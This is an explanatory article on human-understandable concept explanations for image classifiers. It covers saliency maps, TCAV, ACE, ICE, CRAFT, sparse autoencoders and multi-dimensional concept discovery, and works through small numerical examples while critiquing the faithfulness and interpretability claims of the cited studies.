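# Human-understandable concept explanations for image classifiers: segmentation models, faithfulness and human subject studies

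## What is a concept explanation, and what does it add to a heat map?

A concept explanation describes what an image classifier relies on in terms of visual patterns that recur across many images, such as wheels, stripes, fur or water. An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra" or "police van". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so even their developers cannot look up which features of a photograph lead to the answer "zebra". *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method HU-MCD, defines concepts as patterns that the model has learned and that people can associate with visual attributes they understand.

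Concept explanations matter because a classifier can be right for an odd reason. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" in a widely used network was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training photographs they checked for that class, 48 showed a jersey. A network like this can score well on photographs of matches and still fail on a photograph of a ball in a driveway.

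The more common tool for such questions is the saliency map, a heat map that shows which pixels of one image mattered to a prediction. Saliency maps and concept explanations start from the same numbers inside the network, so it helps to follow one image through a network first.

### From pixels to a class score

Most research on visual concepts concerns convolutional neural networks. These dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, according to the Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). Transformers, a different architecture, have since largely replaced them.

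A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. The first layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights, for example 5 by 5 pixels by 3 colours. The network slides each filter over the image. At every position it multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A large result means the patch resembles the filter's pattern. One filter produces one new grid of numbers. Six filters produce six grids, which can be stacked into a single grid with six numbers at every point. The next layer applies its own filters to that grid, and so on. Filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

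ResNet-50, the network that HU-MCD explains, is a typical case. The network, described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), reduces a 224-by-224-pixel image layer by layer to a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each location. This grid is the feature map. It has 2,048 channels, each a 7-by-7 slice with one number per location. The 2,048 numbers at one location form a feature vector, so the network represents the image as 49 feature vectors, each tied roughly to one region.

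Only two steps remain. The network averages the 49 vectors into one (this is called pooling), and a final linear layer turns that average into a score for each of 1,000 classes. Every class has its own 2,048 weights, w, and a constant called the bias, b. If φ is the averaged feature vector, the raw score or logit of the class is

logit = φ · w + b,

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. The class with the highest logit wins.

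For example, suppose a network has two locations and two channels, and a class has the weights (1, 3) and the bias −1. If the feature vectors at the two locations are (4, 0) and (0, 2), they average to (2, 1), and the logit is 2×1 + 1×3 − 1 = 4. Weighting each location before averaging gives the same logit. The weighted values are 4 and 6, which average to 5, and adding the bias gives 4.

That reordering gives us a heat map. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) takes the weighted value at each location (the 4 and the 6), enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the photograph and calls it a class activation map. Because the values combine into the class score, the map shows how much each location contributed. Other saliency methods use gradients to compute how much the logit would change if a pixel, or a value in the feature map, changed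 slightly.

### What the heat map leaves out

The main problem with a heat map is that it keeps only one number per location and discards the feature vector behind it. In the toy network, the second location has a heat of 6 because its feature vector is (0, 2), but a vector of (6, 0) would have produced the same heat from a different channel.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes the difference between a heat map and a concept explanation as the difference between where a model looks and what it sees. Its example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". An ordinary heat map marks the influential regions but doesn't explain the mistake. The concept method traced the decision to two patterns, which the researchers read as "dirt", common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear while clearing snow. These names are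 the researchers' interpretation, but they at least suggest how the error could have arisen. It is even harder for a heat map to distinguish features that occupy the same pixels. In the comparison in *Visual-TCAV* (2024), saliency maps highlight a golf ball but cannot separate its dimples from its round shape, and they highlight a bear's head and feet without showing that fur matters a great deal.

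People also fill this gap with their own expectations. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. They varied how often the caption was correct, so a network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and they tested which it used by removing the captions and measuring accuracy. Then 50 online workers looked at saliency maps from these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. For one network that relied on the picture to recognise cabs, they thought the caption mattered more. The study covered three classes and two saliency methods, so it does not show that every heat map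 misleads people, but the workers' misplaced confidence is hard to dismiss.

Some saliency maps barely depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the maps. Those from a method called Guided Backprop did not change, even though the network had lost everything it learned in training. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes and needs no training. Grobrügge and colleagues cite this work for the claim that saliency maps are independent of the model, but that claim is too broad, because plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM, a popular relative of the class activation map, did change and passed the tests.

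So the stronger complaint is that even a sound heat map carries too little information. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) still raises this complaint, opening with the difficulty of linking pixel importance to meaningful concepts.

### A pattern shared across a dataset

A saliency map also covers only one image. Someone who wants to know how a classifier recognises cats in general has to compare many maps to work out what the bright regions have in common. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) argue in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* that users should not have to do this themselves, because people tend to notice what fits their assumptions (confirmation bias) and cannot tell whether the model uses the common feature they imagine.

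A concept is a visual pattern that recurs across images and corresponds to some structure in the network's feature space, the space of all possible feature vectors. That structure may be a single channel, a direction that mixes many channels, or a set of directions. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines the concept itself as a function that takes an image and returns a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A method then has to find something inside the network from which it can compute that number.

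This definition does not ensure that a concept is useful to a person. Ghorbani and colleagues doubt that a precise definition is easy to give, so they list properties to aim for instead. An example of a concept should be meaningful on its own, like a patch of stripes but unlike a single pixel, and different people should interpret it the same way. Examples of one concept should resemble each other and differ from examples of other concepts. The concept should also matter to the prediction.

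### Concepts that people label in advance

The early methods began with concepts that people had already named and searched the network for a match. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested individual channels, which they call units. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which annotators had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. They turned each unit's activation map into a mask by keeping only the strongest 0.5% of its responses across the whole collection. They then scored the mask against the labelled regions for each concept, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. A unit with a score above 0.04 counted as a detector for its best-matching concept.

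This threshold is lenient, since a mask can pass when its overlap with the labelled region is only a twentieth of the area the two cover together. The researchers report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also showed raters the image patches that activated each unit most and asked whether the assigned label described most of them. For units in the last convolutional layer that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the assigned labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. A unit that responds to something outside the label set gets no credit, even if the pattern is obvious to a person.

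Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method by Kim and colleagues, removes the fixed vocabulary and the restriction to single units. Users define a concept by collecting examples. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations in a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

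The next step is to test whether the zebra logit rises when a zebra photograph's activations move slightly in that direction. The directional derivative S = ∇h · v measures this, where ∇h is the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's activations and v is the CAV. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Any set of pictures yields a direction, even if that direction is meaningless, so the researchers repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a spurious link between "dotted" and zebras.

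Some results matched common sense, such as the relevance of red to fire engines. Others exposed bias, such as the high relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron". In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely followed what each network had used. The workers saw only saliency maps, so the experiment did not test whether people would read TCAV scores correctly.

The score depends only on the sign of S, so a tiny influence counts as much as a large one. In the last feature layer, which is followed only by averaging and a linear step, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Earlier layers allow values in between, but Fel and colleagues point out that gradients grow noisier further from the output.

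The examples may also fail to isolate the intended concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), which generalises CAVs, shows bird photographs in which the concept "breast" depends partly on pixels outside the breast. A more basic limit, as Ghorbani and colleagues note, is that users have to think of a concept before testing it. Few people would have thought to test jerseys for "basketball", for example. Later methods therefore extract concepts automatically.

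### Explaining a model or rebuilding it

Network Dissection and TCAV are post-hoc explanations, meaning that they analyse a trained model without changing it. A concept bottleneck model is instead built around concepts from the start. It first predicts a score for each concept on a list ("has wings", "has a red beak") and then computes the class from those scores alone, so the concepts are necessarily part of the decision. This requires training a new model and, in the standard version, annotating the training images for every concept, which is unattractive to anyone who already has a classifier that works well. A named score also does not guarantee that the model recognises the concept as a person would. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) traced concept scores back to the image and found that they generally rested on regions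 people would not connect with the concept, and that several concepts could share the same regions. *Show and Tell* (2025) describes a bottleneck model that also produces a heat map for each concept, so that users can check where a score comes from.

### Understandable and faithful

How good an explanation is depends on two separate qualities, understandability and faithfulness. Understandability is how well people can recognise, tell apart and describe its concepts. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes.

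A Guided Backprop map of a bird is easy to understand in the loose sense that anyone can make out the bird. But it is not faithful, since Adebayo and colleagues got the same map from a network with random weights.

For the reverse case, Bau and colleagues rotated the feature space of the 256 units in a network's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. Undoing the rotation in the next step leaves every prediction unchanged, so a description of the network in terms of the mixed units is as accurate as one in terms of the originals. But the mixed units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts that a person could name.

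Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability has to be measured separately from a network's ability to classify. Concept explanations therefore need to be tested both with people, to see whether they understand the explanations, and on the model, to see whether the explanations are faithful to it. Grobrügge and colleagues argue that existing methods often favour one of these aims over the other.

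## How are concepts found without labels?

The methods in this section look for patterns that recur in a network's feature vectors. A person then decides what each pattern shows, usually by looking at a few example images. Network Dissection and TCAV instead start from concepts that people have named.

### ACE: clustering pieces of photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues developed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which explains one class at a time. They took 50 training images from each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and cut them into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Superpixel algorithms are fast and need no training, but they group pixels by colour, not by object, so one patch may contain half a wheel and another a wheel with some road attached. ACE cuts every photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces,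 because a whole object needs a larger piece than a texture does.

The classifier only accepts images of a fixed size, so ACE enlarges each piece and fills the area around it with grey. It then runs the result through the network (Inception-V3 in the original experiments) and takes a feature vector from a late layer. K-means sorts these vectors into 25 clusters. It starts with 25 provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. Grouping pieces by their vectors relies on an earlier finding that images whose vectors lie close together in the late layers of such networks also tend to look alike to people.

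Many pieces fit no cluster well, so ACE keeps only the 40 closest to each cluster's centre. It also drops clusters whose pieces come from just one or a few photographs, such as pieces of the grass behind a single police van. It then computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using the cluster's pieces in place of the examples that an analyst would otherwise collect. For police vans, the tyres and the police lettering were important, but asphalt was not, although it appears in almost every picture of the class.

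Ghorbani and colleagues tested the clusters on people in two ways. In the first, 30 participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. In the second, 30 participants saw four pieces from one concept next to four random pieces from the same class and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They also described their choice in one word, and on average 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one set of pictures, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

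The high scores show that the clusters are visually coherent, but this was fairly easy to achieve because ACE had already removed the worst-fitting pieces and the clusters were compared with random pieces of photographs. The one-word answers are more informative but less impressive, since over 40% of participants did not give the most common description. Neither test measured how the classifier uses a concept.

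A bigger problem is that ACE gives the network cut-out pieces, such as a wheel, on a grey background, but the network learned from whole photographs. The shade of grey is sensible because Inception-V3 receives it as zeros, but the border between wheel and grey is still a sharp edge. The network's filters respond to edges, so the feature vector partly describes the outline that the superpixel algorithm drew. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues raise the same concern about the grey filling.

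Resizing can also change a piece's proportions, and it hides the piece's real size. ACE put a small car window and one twice as large in the same concept, which is convenient for the reader but would conceal any difference in how the network treats them. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best for classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and proportion. Vielhaben and colleagues add that the segmentation does not depend on the model, so the pieces may not be meaningful units for it.

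ACE also discards many image pieces without measuring what is lost. Cutting 50 photographs into 15, 50 and 80 pieces each gives about 7,250 pieces, but 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000. Pieces cut at different scales overlap, so discarding six-sevenths of the pieces does not necessarily remove six-sevenths of the visual content. Some discarded pieces may contain things the classifier relies on, but ACE cannot test this because its list of clusters cannot be turned back into feature vectors and run through the rest of the network.

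### ICE: factorising the feature map

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, did away with the cut-outs. Their method, ICE, runs whole photographs through the network and works with the locations in the feature map instead. For ResNet-50, ICE stacks the 49 feature vectors of each of n photographs of a class into a table V with 49n rows and 2,048 columns, and then looks for tables S, P and U such that

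V = SP + U.

Each row of P is a concept, represented as a direction in feature space. S has one row per location and one column per concept, and each entry is the strength of that concept at that location. The product SP is the feature map rebuilt from the concepts alone, and U is the difference between the original feature map and SP. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) chooses S and P to minimise the sum of the squared entries of U, with no negative numbers allowed in S or P.

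Ruling out negative numbers suits these networks, whose feature vectors usually contain none. It also makes the result easier to read, because concepts can only add to a feature vector and never cancel parts of each other. Each concept therefore tends to capture a part, such as an eye or a mouth.

For example, suppose a network has three channels, and three locations have the feature vectors (4, 2, 0), (0, 2, 4) and (2, 2, 2). Two concepts are enough to rebuild them:

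- A = (2, 1, 0)
- B = (0, 1, 2)

The first location is 2A, the second is 2B and the third is A + B, so the rows of S are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the error is zero. Someone who looks at the image regions may find that those with high scores for A all show wheels and those with high scores for B show windows.

Now take a new photograph with two locations, (8, 4, 0) and (6, 0, 6). ICE keeps P fixed and solves only for the scores. The first location is exactly 4A. For the second, the closest match is 2A + 2B = (4, 4, 4), which leaves an error of (2, −4, 2). If the class has the weights (2, 1, 1) and the bias −1, one unit of A adds 2×2 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 5 to the logit and one unit of B adds 3. The photograph averages 3 units of A and 1 unit of B, and the averaged error (1, −2, 1) adds another 1. So

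logit = 15 (from A) + 3 (from B) + 1 (from the error) − 1 (bias) = 18.

The method is called "invertible" because multiplying S by P gives feature vectors again, which the rest of the network can process as usual. Here the rebuilt features give a logit of 17 instead of 18, so the explanation is off by about 6%. Zhang and colleagues measure this error over many images by dividing the total difference in logits by the total size of the original logits. They also count how often the predicted class stays the same.

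These measures can make the factorisation look more accurate than it is. In the example, the concepts miss more than half the length of the second feature vector, but most of the error cancels out in the logit. The measures also leave out the importance that ICE assigns to each concept (the 5 and the 3), as Kumar and Ahuja (2025) note in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, so wrong importance values would not change the result.

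Zhang and colleagues also tried k-means and principal component analysis (PCA) in place of NMF. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the feature vectors vary most, and allows negative numbers. It reproduced the classifier's predictions slightly better than NMF, but people found its concepts harder to recognise.

A drawback of ICE is that it does not outline concepts clearly. Each location in ResNet-50's grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and its feature vector also draws on the surrounding area. To show a concept, ICE enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph and highlights the areas with high scores. The resulting blob may cover a wheel, part of the door and some road.

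### CRAFT: crops, sub-concepts and Sobol indices

CRAFT keeps the factorisation but changes its inputs. Fel and colleagues collect images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, so that the concepts can also account for its mistakes. They take square crops from these images, enlarge each crop to full size and average its feature map into a single vector. NMF then decomposes the vectors into concepts, 25 per class in their experiments. The crops need no grey filling, and modern networks are often trained on crops, so these inputs are less unfamiliar to the network than ACE's cut-outs. But a square rarely matches the outline of an object or part, so a crop of a saw blade will often include some tree trunk.

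The CRAFT paper also criticises ICE for finding concepts that are tied to a position, so that grass at the bottom of an image would count as a different concept from grass at the top. ICE's equations do not support this. ICE gives every location its own row and uses the same P for all of them, so shuffling the rows would not change the concepts. If two patches of grass end up in different concepts, the network must already have given them different feature vectors.

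Averaging over a crop loses a concept's position within the crop. CRAFT recovers the position by computing how the concept's score changes when the pixels change, which gives a separate heat map for each concept.

CRAFT's main addition is that it can split a concept. The last layers of a classifier only need to separate the classes, so they tend to merge the different things that appear in images of one class, and a concept from a late layer can be a confusing mixture. When this happens, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest for the concept and factorises them again at an earlier layer.

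Fel and colleagues tested these sub-concepts on 36 machine learning practitioners and 37 laypeople. Participants saw five crops and tried to pick the one from a different concept of the same class. Laypeople were right 61% of the time for concepts and 67% for sub-concepts. Practitioners were right 70% and 75% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). All four figures are far below the 99% from ACE's intruder test. The studies used different images and questions, so the gap does not show that ACE is better, but it is a good reason not to treat 99% as typical.

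To rank concepts, CRAFT replaces TCAV with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in an output comes from each input. CRAFT draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every concept, multiplies the concept scores by these numbers, rebuilds the feature vector and runs the rest of the network. It repeats this many times. If Y is the logit, the total Sobol index of concept i is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except the i-th)] / Var(Y).

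The numerator is the variance of the logit when only the i-th concept's multiplier varies, averaged over many settings of the other multipliers. If two concepts affect the logit jointly, their joint effect counts toward both indices, so the indices can add up to more than 1.

In the toy example, the rebuilt logit is 15 times A's multiplier plus 3 times B's, minus 1. Variance grows with the square of these coefficients, so A's index is 225/234, or 0.96, and B's is 0.04. But A supplies only 15 of the 18 points that come from concepts, or 83%. The index is therefore useful for ranking concepts but does not measure how much each one contributes to the score. It also has no sign, so a concept that lowers the logit can rank as high as one that raises it, whereas TCAV uses only the sign.

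*Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to a classifier's uncertainty instead of its predictions. In one example, a network labelled a white wolf as a Samoyed, a white breed of dog. The concepts behind the label looked like a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while those behind the uncertainty looked like a wolf's head, fur and legs.

CRAFT shares a weakness with ICE in that NMF may have several solutions. The algorithm alternates between improving S with P fixed and improving P with S fixed, and it may find different concepts depending on where it starts. Fel and colleagues report little variation between runs but can't guarantee it.

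### Sparse autoencoders: one dictionary for all classes

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that ACE, ICE and CRAFT are all forms of dictionary learning. They approximate a table of feature vectors by multiplying a table of scores by a list of concepts, called the dictionary. K-means assigns each feature vector to exactly one concept, so it cannot describe a place that contains both fur and grass. NMF allows any number of concepts in non-negative amounts. On ResNet-50, NMF had a relative reconstruction error of 0.57, compared with 0.66 for K-means, but its concepts varied somewhat more between subsets of the images.

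All three methods build a new dictionary for every class. To find out whether a network uses the same wheel concept for police vans and taxis, someone has to compare two dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn a single dictionary for all classes. It is a small neural network that researchers train on the feature vectors of the network they want to explain. Its first layer, the encoder, turns a feature vector x into a longer list of concept scores z. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from those scores:

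z = TopK(x·W_enc + b)

x̂ = z·W_dec

TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The rows of W_dec are the concepts, so the second equation plays the same role as SP in ICE. Training adjusts both layers until x̂ is close to x. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), z usually has between 2 and more than 100 times as many entries as x. A dictionary of that size is workable because each feature vector uses only a few concepts. For example, a patch of beach may need the concepts for sand and water but not the one for zebra stripes.

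SAEs learn from small batches of data, so they can handle far more images than the standard algorithms for NMF. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for five vision models, including ResNet-50, on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Their usual dictionary had five times as many concepts as the model had channels, or 10,240 for ResNet-50. In DINOv2, a vision model trained without class labels, they found a concept that responded to the shadows of dogs and another that responded to barbers but not to their clients.

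The same researchers found that SAEs can fit the feature vectors well but are unstable. With 2,000 concepts for DINOv2, a TopK SAE explained about 90% of the variance in the feature vectors, while two variants of NMF explained 67% and 55%. Retraining the SAE on the same data from a different random starting point gave a different dictionary. The best matching between concepts from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, compared with about 0.93 for the NMF variants.

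Fel and colleagues roughly interpret such values to mean that half the concepts recur in a second run and half are new. An average of 0.54 could also mean that most concepts return in altered form. Either possibility makes it hard to report reliably what a model relies on. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no counterpart in another run. To address this, they require every concept to be a weighted average of real feature vectors, with small deviations allowed. This raised the similarity to 0.93, and the SAE still explained 89% of the variance.

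Researchers were still working on the problem in October 2026. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspect that the encoder causes it, because it has to estimate all the scores in a single step. ICE and CRAFT instead solve a small optimisation problem for each new image. To test their idea, Choi and colleagues created artificial data from a known dictionary, kept a trained decoder fixed and optimised the scores separately for each feature vector. In one setting, the correlation with the true scores rose from 0.83 to 0.98. Their method, ConSDL, optimises the scores this way throughout training. On two vision and two language models, its dictionaries agreed across runs 17.6% better than the average of six kinds of SAE. In the artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more were also closer to the truth, but agreement does not prove that the concepts are right.

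Even a stable dictionary that rebuilds the features well may be hard to understand. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that the usual structural measures do not test whether the entries match meaningful concepts. On vision models, the entries often match only fragments of a concept. For example, a sparse autoencoder may split grass across several entries, each with a map that misses patches of clearly visible grass.

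In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) attribute this fragmentation partly to SAEs treating each location separately. Shuffling the locations of an image leaves the training objective unchanged, so it doesn't favour an entry that covers a whole lawn over one that covers scattered bits. The same is true of ICE because it ignores the order of its rows. Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the scores into a part that should vary smoothly between neighbouring locations and a part for local detail. It recovered the true concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 artificial settings. On DINOv2, its concepts followed image regions more closely, but it rebuilt the feature vectors less accurately, mainly in the fine detail.

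## How can concepts be made to add up to the classifier's score?

ICE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders rebuild feature vectors only approximately, so their concepts account for only part of the logit. Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), from Vielhaben and colleagues, keeps the part of each feature vector that the concepts don't capture as an extra component, the residual. The contributions of the concepts and the residual therefore add up exactly to the logit, apart from the bias. MCD also lets a concept span several directions in feature space, so a few concepts can cover more of what the classifier uses.

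### From single channels to subspaces

Vielhaben and colleagues distinguish four structures in feature space that could count as a concept, from the most restrictive to the most general:

- **A single channel**, as in Network Dissection.
- **A direction perpendicular to those of all other concepts.** Such a direction can mix many channels. The PCA version of ICE finds concepts of this kind.
- **Any direction**, as in TCAV, ACE and the NMF version of ICE.
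- **A subspace**, which contains every vector that can be built from a given set of directions. This is MCD's definition.

Requiring perpendicular directions is awkward because related features, such as the parts of an animal, may share channels, and training doesn't force the network to keep them apart. Even without that requirement, a single direction may be too narrow to represent a concept. Feature vectors along one direction differ only in strength, but a network might use one mixture of channels for a wheel seen from the side and another for a wheel seen at an angle. A method that gives each concept one direction would have to report two wheel concepts, or a compromise that fits neither view well. A plane containing both directions could represent both views and those in between.

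MCD mainly works on the last feature map, which is followed only by pooling and a linear layer. A linear layer can't exploit curved structures, so Vielhaben and colleagues argue that subspaces are the most general structure worth looking for there. They don't try to make the concepts easier to recognise, because doing so could make a model look more interpretable than it is. They accept that the concepts may confuse non-experts at first.

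### Finding the subspaces

K-means groups vectors that lie close together, but two vectors in the same subspace can be far apart. MCD therefore uses sparse subspace clustering, which Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, base on a different idea: a vector can usually be written as a mix of a few others from its own subspace. Take five feature vectors from a network with four channels:

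- y₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- y₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- y₃ = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- y₄ = (0, 1, 1, 0)
- y₅ = (0, 2, 2, 0)

Here y₃ = y₁ + y₂ and y₅ = 2y₄. Each of y₁, y₂ and y₃ is a linear combination of the other two, so they form one group, and y₄ and y₅ form another. A method that groups vectors by distance could easily get this wrong, because y₄ is closer to y₂ than to y₅.

In general, the algorithm looks for coefficients c such that

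yᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ yⱼ, with cᵢᵢ = 0,

and makes the sum of their absolute values as small as possible. The condition cᵢᵢ = 0 stops a vector from simply representing itself. There are usually infinitely many ways to mix the other vectors, and minimising this sum favours mixes with few ingredients. The algorithm then builds a graph in which the link between vectors i and j has the weight |cᵢⱼ| + |cⱼᵢ|. In the example, the graph falls into two separate pieces. Real data also produce weak links between the pieces, so a final step called spectral clustering divides the graph where the links are weakest.

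Elhamifar and Vidal prove that the mixes never include vectors from the wrong subspace if the data are noise-free and the subspaces are independent, meaning that no subspace contains a non-zero vector that is a sum of vectors from the others. The feature vectors of a real network are noisy and may not lie in subspaces, so the proof makes the method plausible for MCD but does not guarantee the result.

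Vielhaben and colleagues use a variant that tolerates noise. They also remove outliers with a cut-off at the 75th percentile, which would exclude about a quarter of the vectors, and then recompute the mixes. They criticise ACE for using heuristics to discard image pieces, but their outlier removal is open to the same criticism. Unlike ACE, however, MCD can later measure what its concepts fail to cover.

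Next, MCD applies PCA to each cluster and keeps the leading directions, using a standard estimate of the cluster's dimension to decide how many. These directions span the concept subspace. In the main ResNet-50 experiments, a concept had 44 directions on average. The residual consists of all directions perpendicular to every concept.

### Splitting the logit

The concepts and the residual together cover the whole feature space, so MCD can write any feature vector φ as a sum of parts:

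φ = φ¹ + φ² + … + φⁿ + φ⊥,

where φˡ lies in concept l and φ⊥ in the residual. The length |φˡ| is the concept activation, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The local relevance of the concept is

rˡ = φˡ · w,

where w holds the weights of the class. Adding up the relevances of all concepts and the residual gives φ · w, which is the logit without its bias.

For example, let concept A contain all mixtures of channels 1 and 2, and let concept B be the single direction (0, 1, 1, 0). The residual is then channel 4. Take the feature vector φ = (1, 3, 1, 2), the weights w = (2, 2, 1, 0.5) and a bias of zero. Only B can supply the 1 in channel 3, and it has to put a 1 in channel 2 as well. That leaves 2 in channel 2 for A. The weights split in the same way:

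| | Part of φ | Relevance | Part of w | Squared length of the part of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 6 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 5 |
| B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Residual | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Sum | (1, 3, 1, 2) | 10 | (2, 2, 1, 0.5) | 7.25 |

The relevances add up to 10, which is also the logit: 1×2 + 3×2 + 1×1 + 2×0.5.

MCD can do the same at every location before pooling. This gives each concept an activation map, which shows where the concept is present, and a relevance map, which shows where it raises or lowers the logit. The relevance maps of all concepts and the residual add up to the class activation map. MCD illustrates each concept with prototypes, which are the images where the concept's activation peaks highest.

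A concept's activation and relevance can differ considerably. For one photograph of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues interpreted the five concepts as windows with livery, livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. All five raised the logit. The residual, which mainly covered the background, was slightly active but lowered the logit. Across their ten test classes, the correlation between a concept's activation map and the positive part of its relevance map was 0.45.

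The total is guaranteed, but each concept's share depends on which other concepts are on the list. If the method had missed B in the example, A would have a relevance of 8 instead of 6, and the residual would have 2. When concepts overlap, a concept can also get relevance from a feature vector perpendicular to it. For example, (0, 0, 1, 0) is perpendicular to A, but MCD has to split it into (0, 1, 1, 0) from B and (0, −1, 0, 0) from A. A then gets a relevance of −2 and B gets 3, although the logit is only 1.

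The shares may not be unique. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two concepts share a non-zero vector, but Elhamifar and Vidal point out that this is weaker than independence. For instance, three different lines in a plane meet only at zero, but any one of them can be built from the other two. If channel 3 is added to the example as a concept C, the relevances of A, B and C could be 6, 3 and 0, or 8, 0 and 1, and both sets are consistent with the logit. This is probably not a problem in the main experiments, where about five concepts with 44 directions each together fill only a tenth of the 2,048 dimensions, but it could become one with many more concepts.

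### How much of the class weights the concepts cover

Local relevance explains one image. For a whole class, MCD splits the weights w instead of a feature vector and defines completeness as

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|².

In the example, |w|² is 9.25 and the residual accounts for 0.25 of that, so η is about 0.97, meaning the concepts cover about 97% of the squared length of the weights.

This 97% can't be divided among the concepts by squared length, because the squared lengths in the table add up to only 7.25. The missing 2 is twice the product wᴬ · wᴮ, which is zero only if the two parts are perpendicular. In practice, MCD's concepts overlap, and the typical angle between two concepts of a class was about 68 degrees. Grobrügge and colleagues write that the global relevance scores add up to the classifier's weights, but this is true only of the vectors wˡ, not of their lengths.

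Vielhaben and colleagues try to bound the discrepancy using the principal angles between concepts, which compare the most closely aligned directions of two subspaces. Their lower bound does not hold in general. In the example, A and B have a single principal angle of 45 degrees, but wᴬ and wᴮ are 72 degrees apart. The formula then gives a lower bound of 11.7 for |w|², but the actual value is 9.25.

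Forcing the concepts to be perpendicular would solve this problem. Vielhaben and colleagues tried it, but for a photograph of a golden retriever, almost all the relevance went to one concept, and the method no longer separated the dog's head from its fur. They therefore preferred overlapping concepts.

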